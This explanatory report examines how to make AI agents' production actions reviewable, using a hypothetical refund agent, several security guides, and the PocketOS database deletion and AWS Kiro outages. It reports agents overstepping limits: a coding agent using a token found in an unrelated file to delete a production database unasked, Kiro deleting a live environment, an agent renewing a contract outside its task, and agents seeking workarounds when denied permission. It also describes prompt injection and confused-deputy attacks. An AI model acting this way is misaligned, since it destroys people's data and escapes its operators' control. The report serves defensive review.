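# Making AI agents' actions in production reviewable: who is responsible, what exactly is done, under which conditions, and who repairs it

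## What a reviewer needs to know about an automated action

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are other programs such as a payment service, a database or a mail server. Companies now let agents delete data, change infrastructure, spend money and write to customers in live systems. Other people have to review those actions, such as an engineer before a change goes out, an auditor at the end of the quarter, or a manager handling a customer's complaint. They cannot question the agent as they would an employee, or predict its actions by reading its code as they could with older software.

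Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the 80 dollars back. The shop's agent reads the message, looks up the order and makes a tool call, which is a request to the payment service to refund 80 dollars on that order to the card that paid for it. The call carries a token, a digital credential that lets its holder call a service with certain permissions. In a well-built system, the request first goes to an enforcement point, where a program outside the model lets the action through, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. The program applies a policy, a set of written rules that a machine can read. The shop's policy might let refunds under 100 dollars through, send those between 100 and 500 dollars to a supervisor and block anything larger. *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) uses the same two thresholds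 for an agent that makes purchases. If the request passes, the payment service moves the money and the agent writes back to the customer.

Even the $80 refund is a consequential action, meaning one that changes production systems, money, sensitive data or other people's affairs and may be hard to reverse. If the money goes to the wrong card, the shop has to ask a stranger to return it.

### The four things to identify

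To judge the refund, a reviewer has to identify the responsible principal, the exact action, the preconditions and the recovery owner.

The responsible principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts and who answers for the result. Here that is the shop, and within it probably whoever decided that an agent may issue refunds. The exact action is the operation, its target and its parameters, stated so precisely that any change would make it a different action. If the action is to refund 80 dollars on this order to this card, refunding 90 dollars would be another action. A precondition is a fact about the world or the permission that must be checked and found true when the action runs. For this refund, the order must be paid for and not yet refunded, and the agent's permission must still be valid. The recovery owner is the named person or team that must stop, undo or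 repair the action if it goes wrong.

A reviewer cannot learn all of this at the same moment.

| | Before the agent starts | While the refund runs | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible principal | Who authorised refunds by agent | Whether this request falls under that authorisation | Whether the records connect the payment to that person |
| Exact action | Only a range, such as refunds under 100 dollars | The order, the amount and the card | What the payment service really did |
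| Preconditions | The list of checks | Whether each condition holds now | Evidence of the checks, since the facts may have changed |
| Recovery owner | The name, and the means that person has | Whether that person can step in | What needs repair, and whether anyone has repaired it |

A reviewer needs to know the conditions under which an action was allowed, which people often overlook. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical example. An organisation lets an agent sort customer support tickets and look up accounts. It adds a scheduling component from another company without reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access once, at start-up. An attacker then takes over the component. The permission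 was valid when it was granted, but nobody checks it again, and the agent keeps relying on the stored "allow". The attacker can therefore reach account functions that should have required a fresh check for every request, and from there the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, also spreads checks over the whole task. At the start, the company verifies the agent and ties the task to whoever initiated it and to a permitted scope. During the work, it checks each consequential action against that scope, current policy and any required approval. When the task ends, temporary authority expires and someone reviews the lasting effects.

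### Two meanings of "principal"

In computer security, a principal is any identity that a system can recognise and give permissions to. In law and everyday speech, it is the person on whose behalf somebody else acts. Writers on agents mix the two meanings. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. OpenAI also treats the agent as a "non-human principal", but lists the "initiating principal", the party that started the task, first among the things to record.

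Suppose the shop's agent logs in as "refund-agent-7". That name identifies a principal in the first sense. An investigator can use it to find which software sent the request, but not who is responsible for the 80 dollars. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued advice in August 2026 that, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC* report, recommends making actions attributable to a particular system or user. A log that names only "refund-agent-7" would meet that recommendation without identifying a responsible person.

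Even a correct software identity can mislead a reviewer. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did carry out every step. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks a permission gets a program that has it to act for them.

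The customer is not the principal in either sense. The message about the kettle is a reason to consider a refund, but it does not authorise one, even if it contains the words "refund me 400 dollars at once". Díaz and colleagues' first requirement is that the system reliably distinguish instructions from an authorised controlling user from every other input. This is hard to do inside the model because current language models do not rigorously separate instructions from other text. Attackers exploit this weakness through prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

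According to OpenAI, the person or organisation that deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. The NCSC stated in May 2026, as reprinted by New Business, that humans remain accountable for the decision to deploy a system, the access it has, the safeguards around it and the consequences of its operation. Neither statement identifies the responsible person when several companies are involved, as is usually the case. For the refund, one company trains the model, another may run the platform, the shop configures the agent and an employee sets it to work. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that each of these actors controls different layers of security.

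Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty more openly in an earlier OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. Each party can blame the others, because the model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval, the user could have declined to delegate purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. They propose that, at a minimum, at least one human or legal entity should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated, but they don't give a rule for choosing which one.

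The 2026 guide is more specific about the division of labour. Where a provider runs the agent platform, responsibility for securing the service and keeping customers' data separate often shifts to the provider. The customer still decides who may use the agent, what data it can reach, what authority it has and when a person must approve. This split is sensible, though the guide comes from a company that sells the models and would rather the deployer answered for the outcome. Either way, the shop should record the name of its own responsible person before the first refund, because settling the question afterwards means an argument among parties who all have something to lose.

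### Reasoning that varies and permission that does not

An agent that receives the kettle message twice may issue a refund the first time and offer a replacement the second. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute this to randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text it sees, and changes in the systems it is connected to. Nobody can therefore tell a reviewer in advance exactly what the agent will do.

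Díaz and colleagues describe what Google calls policy engines, which control what an agent may do. These programs work outside the model's reasoning and intercept each action before it runs, then allow it, block it or ask the user to confirm. They are deterministic, so the same request, rules and facts always produce the same result. If the shop blocks refunds above 500 dollars, a tester can send a request for 501 dollars a thousand times and should see it refused every time, whatever reasoning produced the request. People can therefore test an authority boundary, an enforced limit on what an agent may do without a new decision by someone else, even though the model behind it is probabilistic.

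Such a test covers only what its rule writers foresaw, and Díaz and colleagues concede that writing rules for a large range of actions is complex and scales badly. In their example, an agent sends an email after reading a document. A simple rule on "send" cannot distinguish a summary the user requested from an email that leaks the document's contents to an attacker.

OpenAI describes a case where every rule works and the result is still wrong. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep the invoices moving. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, but renewal means entering a contract, which nobody gave the agent the task of doing. An employee would probably have noticed the new commitment and asked. Conventional software would have stopped because renewal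 was not in its rules. OpenAI proposes tying authority to the task, so that routine invoices go through and new commitments go to a person. This helps if someone has described the task precisely enough for a machine to determine where it ends, but writing that description then becomes much of the difficulty.

Both companies see a use for a second model that reviews the first in unclear cases. Díaz and colleagues note that such checks can catch subtle patterns that fixed rules miss, but that novel attacks can fool them too and they offer no absolute guarantee. OpenAI's rule is that advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. A review model should therefore be used in addition to the 500-dollar limit.

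A reviewer needs to know how much harm an action can still do after all enforced limits have been applied, which security people call the blast radius. OpenAI separates this from the "reachable surface", which is everything the agent can access or do, and adds a third measure, the maximum completed effect, which is the worst outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required. If the shop's agent can issue 50 refunds an hour of up to 100 dollars each, and nobody looks at them for twelve hours overnight, the maximum completed effect is 60,000 dollars. A cap on the night's total would protect the shop better than a lower limit on each refund. Payment controls also don't prevent harm of other kinds, so if the agent can read every customer's address, requiring a supervisor to approve outgoing payments doesn't protect the addresses it has already read.

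### Where these demands are written down

The fullest of the three main documents is OpenAI's, from August 2026. An access request, in its scheme, should answer four questions:

1. Who or what is acting?
2. On whose behalf is it acting?
3. For what purpose, and within what bounds?
4. How can another system verify and audit that story?

The first two distinguish the software identity from the party behind it, which is a real improvement over a log of agent names. OpenAI covers recovery outside the four, in a separate rule for what it calls consequential boundaries: production changes, movements of sensitive data, and material financial or external actions. For each boundary, a company should define an enforced limit, the required approval and a recovery path. For the shop, that might mean a block at 500 dollars, a supervisor's approval from 100 dollars, and a procedure for recovering a mistaken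 refund.

OpenAI also lists the minimum that a company should record:

- the initiating principal, the agent's identity and the task
- the relevant context and policy, with sensitive content cut down or blacked out
- the tool action and its destination
- the required approvals and the enforcement decisions
- the result and its material effect
- links to the company's existing security data

The third item is a little too thin to reconstruct an exact action. "Refund, to this card" includes the tool action and destination but not the amount. Díaz and colleagues are more careful on this one point and want logs to include the parameters the agent passed to each tool. Neither document specifies a format that would let an outsider compare different companies' records.

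The Google paper, from May 2025, is shorter and more general, and rests on three principles. First, agents must have well-defined human controllers, and the system should ask for explicit human confirmation before critical or irreversible actions. Second, agents' powers must be limited, and the limits should fit the current task. For example, an agent helping with creative writing should be unable to delete files during that task. Third, agents' actions must be observable, as must their planning where feasible. A policy engine applies preconditions through rules that can depend on the current context and on what the agent has just done, such as reading data from a suspicious source.

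The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are strictest about identity and delegation. An organisation should keep a registry of its agents and deny access to any agent or key not listed in it. Agents should authenticate again before every privileged call. They should not be able to change their own privileges, or to pass on authority without an expiry time and a recorded grant chain. The chain shows who gave which permission to whom, from the first person to the last piece of software. If the shop's agent starts a second agent to handle the payment, the chain should lead from the second agent to the first, and then to the employee who authorised refunds. The agencies also want policies that define legal accountability and risk ownership.

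### How much to let agents do

The documents disagree on the scope of agents' work. The six agencies write that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". OpenAI recommends that a company start with a clearly defined purpose and narrow access, then consider expanding what the agent can do as evidence accumulates that the limits work. Before each expansion, the security team should understand what authority it is adding, confirm that someone has approved it, and check that monitoring and recovery are still adequate.

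The gap is narrower than those two statements make it look. The agencies recommend phased deployment "with progressively increasing access and autonomy", and they explain at length how people should approve high-impact actions, which would have little point if agents never attempted any. They probably mean the limit to low-risk work to be temporary. They advise putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

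The agencies and OpenAI disagree mainly about whether a company can trust its own evidence. The agencies say existing evaluations of agents are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, which makes reliable validation nearly impossible. If that is right, a good six-month record on small refunds is weak grounds for allowing large ones. OpenAI assumes that testing the boundary with malicious inputs and realistic failures can justify the next step. That seems correct for a hard limit on amounts, because the test does not depend on predicting the model's behavior, but it is much less clear for the subscription renewal.

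*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by the deputy head of information security at the AI company Anthropic, warns that refusing employees' requests for agents leads to "shadow adoption", in which people connect agents anyway and the security team has no data on what they do. This is a fair point against a blanket ban, although it comes from another seller of agents, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular agent should be able to pay out 5,000 dollars unattended. For that decision, the agencies recommend that the organisation classify each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when a person must approve. Most shops would probably classify an 80-dollar refund as low-risk, but they may not classify access to the associated card details that way.

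### Who owns recovery

All of this is advice. Díaz and colleagues "propose" their principles to developers, and OpenAI calls its document a practical guide. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which co-wrote the May guidance with five others, only encourages organisations to adopt it, and the text ends with a disclaimer of liability. The newer documents are also advisory. In October 2026 the NSA and two other US bodies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents with highly capable agents, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) document *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The NCSC issued its interim advice in August 2026 after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC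 Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance is still in development.

The advice is also least precise about who repairs the damage. Díaz and colleagues name no owner for recovery and rely on confirmation before the action to protect against irreversible harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors and adverse outcomes, and to test procedures for recovering from a compromised agent. But the rollback they describe returns a system to "known-good agent behaviours", which does not recover the shop's money. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC's companion advice is that organisations should decide before deployment who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. That list does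 not include who repairs the damage. The October practices from NIST and its partners have a separate recovery stage, but its only practice is to verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume.

OpenAI comes closest. Besides the recovery path for each boundary, it calls for an accountable owner on record for every agent, and for each production deployment a document that sets out who responds, how to stop unsafe work and what must happen before work resumes. It warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations, since a token already issued to another service may remain valid after the task ends, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. After the steps for stopping and containing the problem, OpenAI says to "repair the affected state" but does not say who should do it. The responders are usually security staff, who can shut down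 refund-agent-7 within minutes but may have no authority to recall a payment or decide what the shop owes a customer whose refund went to someone else's card. The shop itself has to name someone responsible for repairs, most likely from the payments team, and give that person the access the job requires.

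## The PocketOS database deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held its customers' live data. Nobody had requested the deletion. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. It kept the database with Railway, a cloud provider. Unlike the shop's refund agent, which is invented, this agent was real. It was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

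Both main accounts come from interested parties. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X on 25 April, while he still feared that three months of data were permanently lost. Three days later, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, gave the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two men agree on which request deleted the data but disagree about the tokens and the backups.

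### From a staging task to an empty database

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, roughly a key or login that did not work. According to Crane, it then decided on its own to fix this by deleting a volume, which on Railway is a virtual disk that holds a database's files.

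The agent needed a token to delete a volume, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created that token to add and remove custom domains (web addresses) for its services through Railway's command-line tool. The agent used the token in a single request to Railway. By Crane's count, the production volume was gone nine seconds later, and apparently so were its backups.

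The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the database and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the records of Stripe, the payment company. Stripe was still billing his newest customers, but their accounts were missing from the restored database.

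### An exact identifier that told nobody anything

Both Crane and Abdelwahab reproduce the request. It went to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions. A header contained the token, and the body named one operation, `volumeDelete`, and one target, a volume whose identifier starts with `3d2c42fb`.

This action is exact in the same sense as the kettle refund, but an engineer who saw that line in a log could not have told whether the volume held test data or every rental booking since January. The identifier is an arbitrary string, and the request doesn't include the volume's name, its environment or the service that depends on it.

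Railway keeps those facts elsewhere. *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, as it stood ten days before the incident, distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in one environment. jason-tan-swe's *Railway GraphQL Collection*, a third-party copy of the company's API requests, includes a separate query that takes a volume's identifier and returns its environment, service, size and location. The agent was not required to look any of this up before deleting. The deletion call takes the volume, not the instance, so a caller thinking about one environment may specify a volume that extends beyond it. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether that happened here or whether the agent picked a production disk.

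People make the same mistake. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) is a report by another Railway customer, whose database would not start on 13 April because two volumes were attached to it at the same path. The customer used the same API call to delete one of the volumes, which turned out to hold the production data.

A useful record would therefore include a plain description of the request, such as "delete the disk behind PocketOS's live database". The identifier has to be looked up when the request arrives, because after the deletion there may be nothing left to look up.

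### Who had authorised a deletion

Nobody had asked the agent to delete the database. PocketOS had given it a staging task, and the agent later wrote to Crane, "you never asked me to delete anything". Railway's API had no way to check this. Abdelwahab explains that the API handled the request like one from a deployment script, where any caller with a valid token can name an operation and the API runs it.

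The token was an account token, Railway's broadest kind. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation, such a token lets its holder do anything its owner can do, across all the owner's projects. Railway therefore in effect treated the caller as the account holder. Two-factor login would not have helped, because the requirement that Railway (2026) let administrators impose in January did not apply to API tokens.

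The two companies disagree about how the agent got its access. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said in a statement that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane told critics on social media, "Didn't give it access, it found it," Information Age reported. Crane is right that he didn't intend to give the agent this access, but an agent that can read a developer's files can use any key it finds in them. It therefore had every permission those keys carried, whatever its task.

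In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Aaron Rose of Check Point argues that an agent needs its own account with only the permissions it needs. Check Point sells security products, but the advice fits this case. A separate account would have made it possible to distinguish the agent's actions from its owner's in Railway's records. It would have limited the agent only if the agent also had no access to the owner's keys.

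### Whether a narrower token existed

Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning all-powerful, and that customers cannot limit a token by operation, environment or resource. He was wrong about environments and resources. Railway's *Public API Reference* already described, in January 2026, a project token that works only in one environment of one project. The agent's request shows that PocketOS was not using a project token, because those are sent in a different header.

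He was right about operations. Even in December 2026, Railway's documentation sorts its API tokens by what they can reach, and lists none that can change a domain but not delete a volume. This weakens Abdelwahab's statement that "the right scope existed". If the domains belonged to the live service, as seems likely, the narrowest token for the job was a project token for production. That token would have kept the agent out of everything else PocketOS had on Railway, but nothing in the documentation suggests that it would have prevented the agent from deleting the production volume.

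Customers had asked for read-only access before the incident. In a forum thread that mariocodesforfun opened about it, another customer wrote that a read-only token would give some peace of mind when using Railway's command-line tool with AI agents. Railway also knew that people struggled with the existing choices. In January, when it announced a login button through which users approve specific permissions, Railway (2026) wrote that customers who connected an outside service had previously had to create a token with the right scope by hand and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions". Abdelwahab concedes that the token page did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

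### Conditions that went unchecked

The deletion would have been harmless only if the volume belonged to staging, no live service depended on it, a recent copy existed somewhere safe, and someone at PocketOS wanted it gone. Railway's API checked none of these conditions, and it did not ask the caller to type the volume's name. Typing the name is one of the confirmations Crane now wants, as long as an agent cannot complete it alone. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

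The remaining safeguards were on the agent's side, and Crane says they failed together. One was a written instruction, which the agent later quoted, never to run destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git manages versions of code, and deleting a disk at a cloud provider is not a git command, so the rule as quoted did not strictly cover the deletion. A broader rule might have helped, but it would still have been text for the model to read, with no program enforcing it. Crane reaches the same conclusion and wants enforcement in the API and the token system.

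Cursor also advertises guardrails in its documentation that can stop commands from destroying production systems. Crane doesn't explain why they didn't stop this command, or whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. He cites an earlier failure, in December 2025, in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug after an agent kept running commands even though a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

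The only evidence of what the agent took the volume to be is its reply when Crane asked. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. The guess is plausible, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model composes such explanations from patterns in its training data and the current conversation. The reply is therefore weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

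### Lost backups, or backups that looked lost

Crane believed the backups were lost because Railway stores a volume's backups in the volume itself. He quoted Railway's documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Such backups protect against a bad software update, but not against an action that destroys the volume.

Abdelwahab says instead that the API call set off a cascading delete, in which removing one record also removes the records that depend on it, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also keeps what he calls disaster backups at another site, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. He says PocketOS got all its data back. Crane confirmed the recovery, though neither says which kind of backup supplied the data or how old it was. PC Gamer's *Here we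 go again* describes the backup only as more recent than the one Crane had used.

Disaster backups saved PocketOS's data, but Crane had good reason to think it was lost. A Railway employee had told antjanlaban that the API deletes immediately and permanently, and had not mentioned a disaster backup. Some months before the incident, tlonny had raised the same danger on Railway's forum in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. Railway's *Backups* page still carried the warning in December 2026. The October version of Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* states more bluntly that if someone deletes the volume or the project, only copies that the customer has exported and stored offsite survive. Customers who follow these instructions cannot plan on a disaster backup.

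Crane noticed the deletion almost at once. Within ten minutes he had written publicly to Cooper, who replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Crane still had no answer on whether Railway could recover anything. According to Leib, news of the recovery came on Sunday, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement with the date 27 April, a Monday. Time zones may explain the difference.

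Cooper says his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, and Crane has praised him for it. This fits Crane's angry first post if the half-hour began with their direct contact and not with the public message on Friday. The restore was quick, but for about two days nobody who could do it had taken charge of it. PocketOS could not restore the data alone, and Railway had not published any commitment on how soon it would respond to such a loss, which is one of the things Crane demands.

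### What Railway changed

By the time Abdelwahab wrote, Railway had made two technical repairs and promised to look at a third problem.

| Change | Step it would have broken | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Volumes deleted through the API stay recoverable for 48 hours | One request destroying the production data | The agent can still send the request, and someone has to notice in time |
| Backups also get a delayed deletion | The backups vanishing from view along with the volume | Wiping a volume still deletes its backups |
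| A review of how Railway presents token scopes | PocketOS creating an all-powerful token for work on domains | Old tokens keep their reach, and a production token may still delete production data |

The 48-hour delay matters most. Railway's *Changelog #0288*, published on 1 May, says that a runaway script or an overeager agent can no longer wipe out data in a single round trip. With the delay in place, Crane could have undone the deletion himself that Friday afternoon. The delay works however badly the agent reasoned and whether or not anyone chose the right token.

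Railway already had a way to restore deleted volumes, which the titles in its *Changelog* date to August 2025, eight months before the incident. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply on Railway's behalf explained that dashboard deletions had long had a grace period but this API operation had not. Cooper called the operation a legacy endpoint, but Railway's public documentation presented it as an ordinary example that same month and warned that deletion was permanent.

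The 48-hour delay also does not cover wiping a volume, which erases its data but leaves the volume in place. In May, a customer reported in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) that they had accidentally replaced a production volume. The reply was that the 48 hours apply to a deleted volume, but that if the customer had wiped it, there was "no path forward".

The review of tokens has had less visible effect. In August, Railway told AI agents in published instructions to choose the narrowest token that does the job. This is sensible, but it leaves the decision to the agent. In December, Railway still offered the same kinds of API token. It has added access groups, which control which people can see which projects, but points out that they do not change what a workspace token gives access to.

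None of these repairs would have stopped the agent from deciding to delete something or from finding a token on the computer. To address those risks, Abdelwahab recommends Railway's remote MCP server, a connection designed for AI tools, which Railway had announced a week before the incident. The user logs in through a browser and picks which projects the agent may touch, and no long-lived token is stored in a file. Crane distrusts the server because he believes it uses the same permissions. Abdelwahab says its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That is an overstatement, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target. An agent that finds an old token can also call the API directly instead of using the server, as this one did.

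### The customer's fault or the platform's

The case against PocketOS starts with Crane's admission, quoted by PC Gamer, that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer." The company had created the broadest token available for a narrow job and left it where an agent could read it. Railway had documented that API deletion was permanent and that backups would not survive a wipe. PocketOS evidently kept no recent copy outside Railway, and a nightly export would have reduced the loss to a day's bookings. Under OpenAI's standard, whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome, which is enough to make PocketOS responsible.

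Crane replies that he had paid for protections that did not exist, and he compares PocketOS to a driver whose car turns out to have no airbags. The comparison is a little generous to PocketOS, since the documentation did disclose some of what was missing. But Railway gave people two days to reconsider a deletion made in its dashboard, and gave programs no such delay. Its staff had explained this difference to antjanlaban after a very similar loss, days before the PocketOS deletion. Crane also says that Railway was promoting its MCP server to users of coding agents on 23 April, the day before his database was deleted.

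PocketOS is to blame for the agent being able to delete the database, and Railway for how much damage one mistaken deletion did. Railway seems to bear more of the blame. A company that tries to keep every key off its developers' machines will sometimes miss one, but Railway already had a delay on deletions that would have limited the damage, and it extended that delay to the API within four days of the story becoming public. Anysphere's share of the blame is harder to judge because neither it nor Anthropic had commented when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

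This division makes little difference to the rental firms. They had bought their software from PocketOS, had no say in where PocketOS kept its keys or backups, and had customers waiting at the counter on Saturday morning. For them, the responsible principal was PocketOS, even though only Railway could restore the data.

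## The Amazon outages and the dispute over who was responsible

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took down AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, use to track their spending. Unlike PocketOS and Railway, which were separate companies and could blame each other, Amazon had built the agent, ran the platform and employed the engineer. People still disagreed about who was responsible.

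### Two accounts of the December interruption

The Financial Times published the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro, the AWS coding tool, make certain changes in mid-December. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", the set of resources the service ran on. Amazon published a rebuttal almost immediately.

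| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Scope | A system used by customers | Cost Explorer only, in one of 39 regions worldwide, with no inquiries from customers |
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | User error, through a misconfigured role |
| Second person's approval | Normally required, but not for these changes | Mandatory for production access since the incident |
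| Another incident | One, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer | None that affected AWS |

The two explanations are compatible. On AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and called this an access control issue and "not an AI autonomy issue". Those permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why anyone or anything chose to delete a live environment. Amazon didn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro made that choice.

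The disagreement about the outage's size is harder to resolve. Thirteen hours is not brief, although customers can wait longer for a spending report than for a payment. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS bills and a persistent critic of the company, objects to the figure of one region in 39. Quinn writes that Cost Explorer went down for the whole mainland China partition, which is separate from the rest of AWS. An AWS customer in China would have cared about that, not about the other 38 regions.

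Amazon first told the Financial Times that the other incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So a second incident apparently did happen, and the dispute is about which division it belonged to.

### An agent that looks like its operator

According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. This arrangement is common and convenient, since nobody has to set up anything new for the agent. Such an agent doesn't need to find a key in a stray file, as the agent at PocketOS did, because it already has its operator's access.

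Suppose an engineer called Dana has to fix a fault in a service. She signs in and takes on a maintenance role, for which AWS issues temporary credentials, and then starts an agent in the same session. When the agent sends AWS a request to delete an environment, it uses Dana's credentials, and AWS checks only whether the role permits deletion. Because it does, AWS deletes the environment and logs the deletion as an action by the maintenance role in Dana's session.

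That entry records the operation, the target, the time and whose credentials authorised it. It doesn't show whether Dana typed the command or the agent chose it, or what she had asked the agent to do. Logs often include the name of the program that sent a request, but the program usually supplies that name itself, so the name is weak evidence of what sent the request.

The reviewer also can't tell whether Dana knew the deletion was about to happen. AWS says that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. If the engineer in December read a request to delete the environment and approved it, "user error" is a fair description. If the engineer had earlier told Kiro to proceed without asking, the mistake was to trust the agent with a role that could destroy the service. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers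 had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the second possibility. Neither Amazon's statements nor a log of the kind described here could establish which happened. The reviewer would need the agent's own session history, with the instructions it received and any approvals.

### Giving the agent its own name

By June 2026, every agent at Amazon had an independent identity, according to Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security who spoke to The Register. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that activity logs now read "this agent did this on behalf of Eric" instead of "Eric did this". This covers the first two of OpenAI's four questions: who is acting and on whose behalf.

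With such a log, a reviewer could see at once that software had sent the deletion in Dana's session. In an emergency, the company could cut off the agent without locking out the engineer who has to repair the damage. It could also count agents' and engineers' mistakes separately. Amazon said in February that it had seen no evidence that errors were more common with AI tools, but it is hard to see how anyone could check this if agents' and engineers' actions are logged under the same names.

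Giving an agent a separate identity doesn't limit what it can do, so Amazon adds fixed rules that prohibit destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower policies generated for each task and the user's intent. The fixed rules would have been the most useful in December, if they covered deleting that environment. The generated policies depend on software correctly inferring what the user wanted, which the agent can also get wrong.

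Brandwine also described a failure he calls goal-seeking, which can happen without an attacker. For example, an agent asked to upgrade a database fixes on deleting and recreating it. If told that it lacks permission, the agent looks for another way to do so. Explaining that the deletion would harm production works much better, he said, though this only advises the agent and doesn't block the deletion.

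The example closely resembles what Kiro reportedly did, whether or not Brandwine had Kiro in mind. It weakens Amazon's claim in February that the involvement of AI tools was "a coincidence". If agents are known to get stuck on deleting and recreating, a company that gives them a broad role is taking a foreseeable risk, even though a person with too broad a role can also delete the wrong thing, as Amazon says.

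### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site then had four severe incidents in one week, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The worst came on 5 March, when shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 22,000 users complained to the outage tracker Downdetector and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

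The figures for lost orders come from Business Insider, which saw internal Amazon documents. According to NDTV's summary of that report, an incident on 2 March caused wrong delivery times at checkout, about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and the outage on 5 March led to another 6.3 million lost orders. Some of those customers presumably bought the same things later, so the order figures may overstate the lost sales.

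The argument about AI began again over a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The Financial Times saw two versions. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied on 11 March that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the one incident that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

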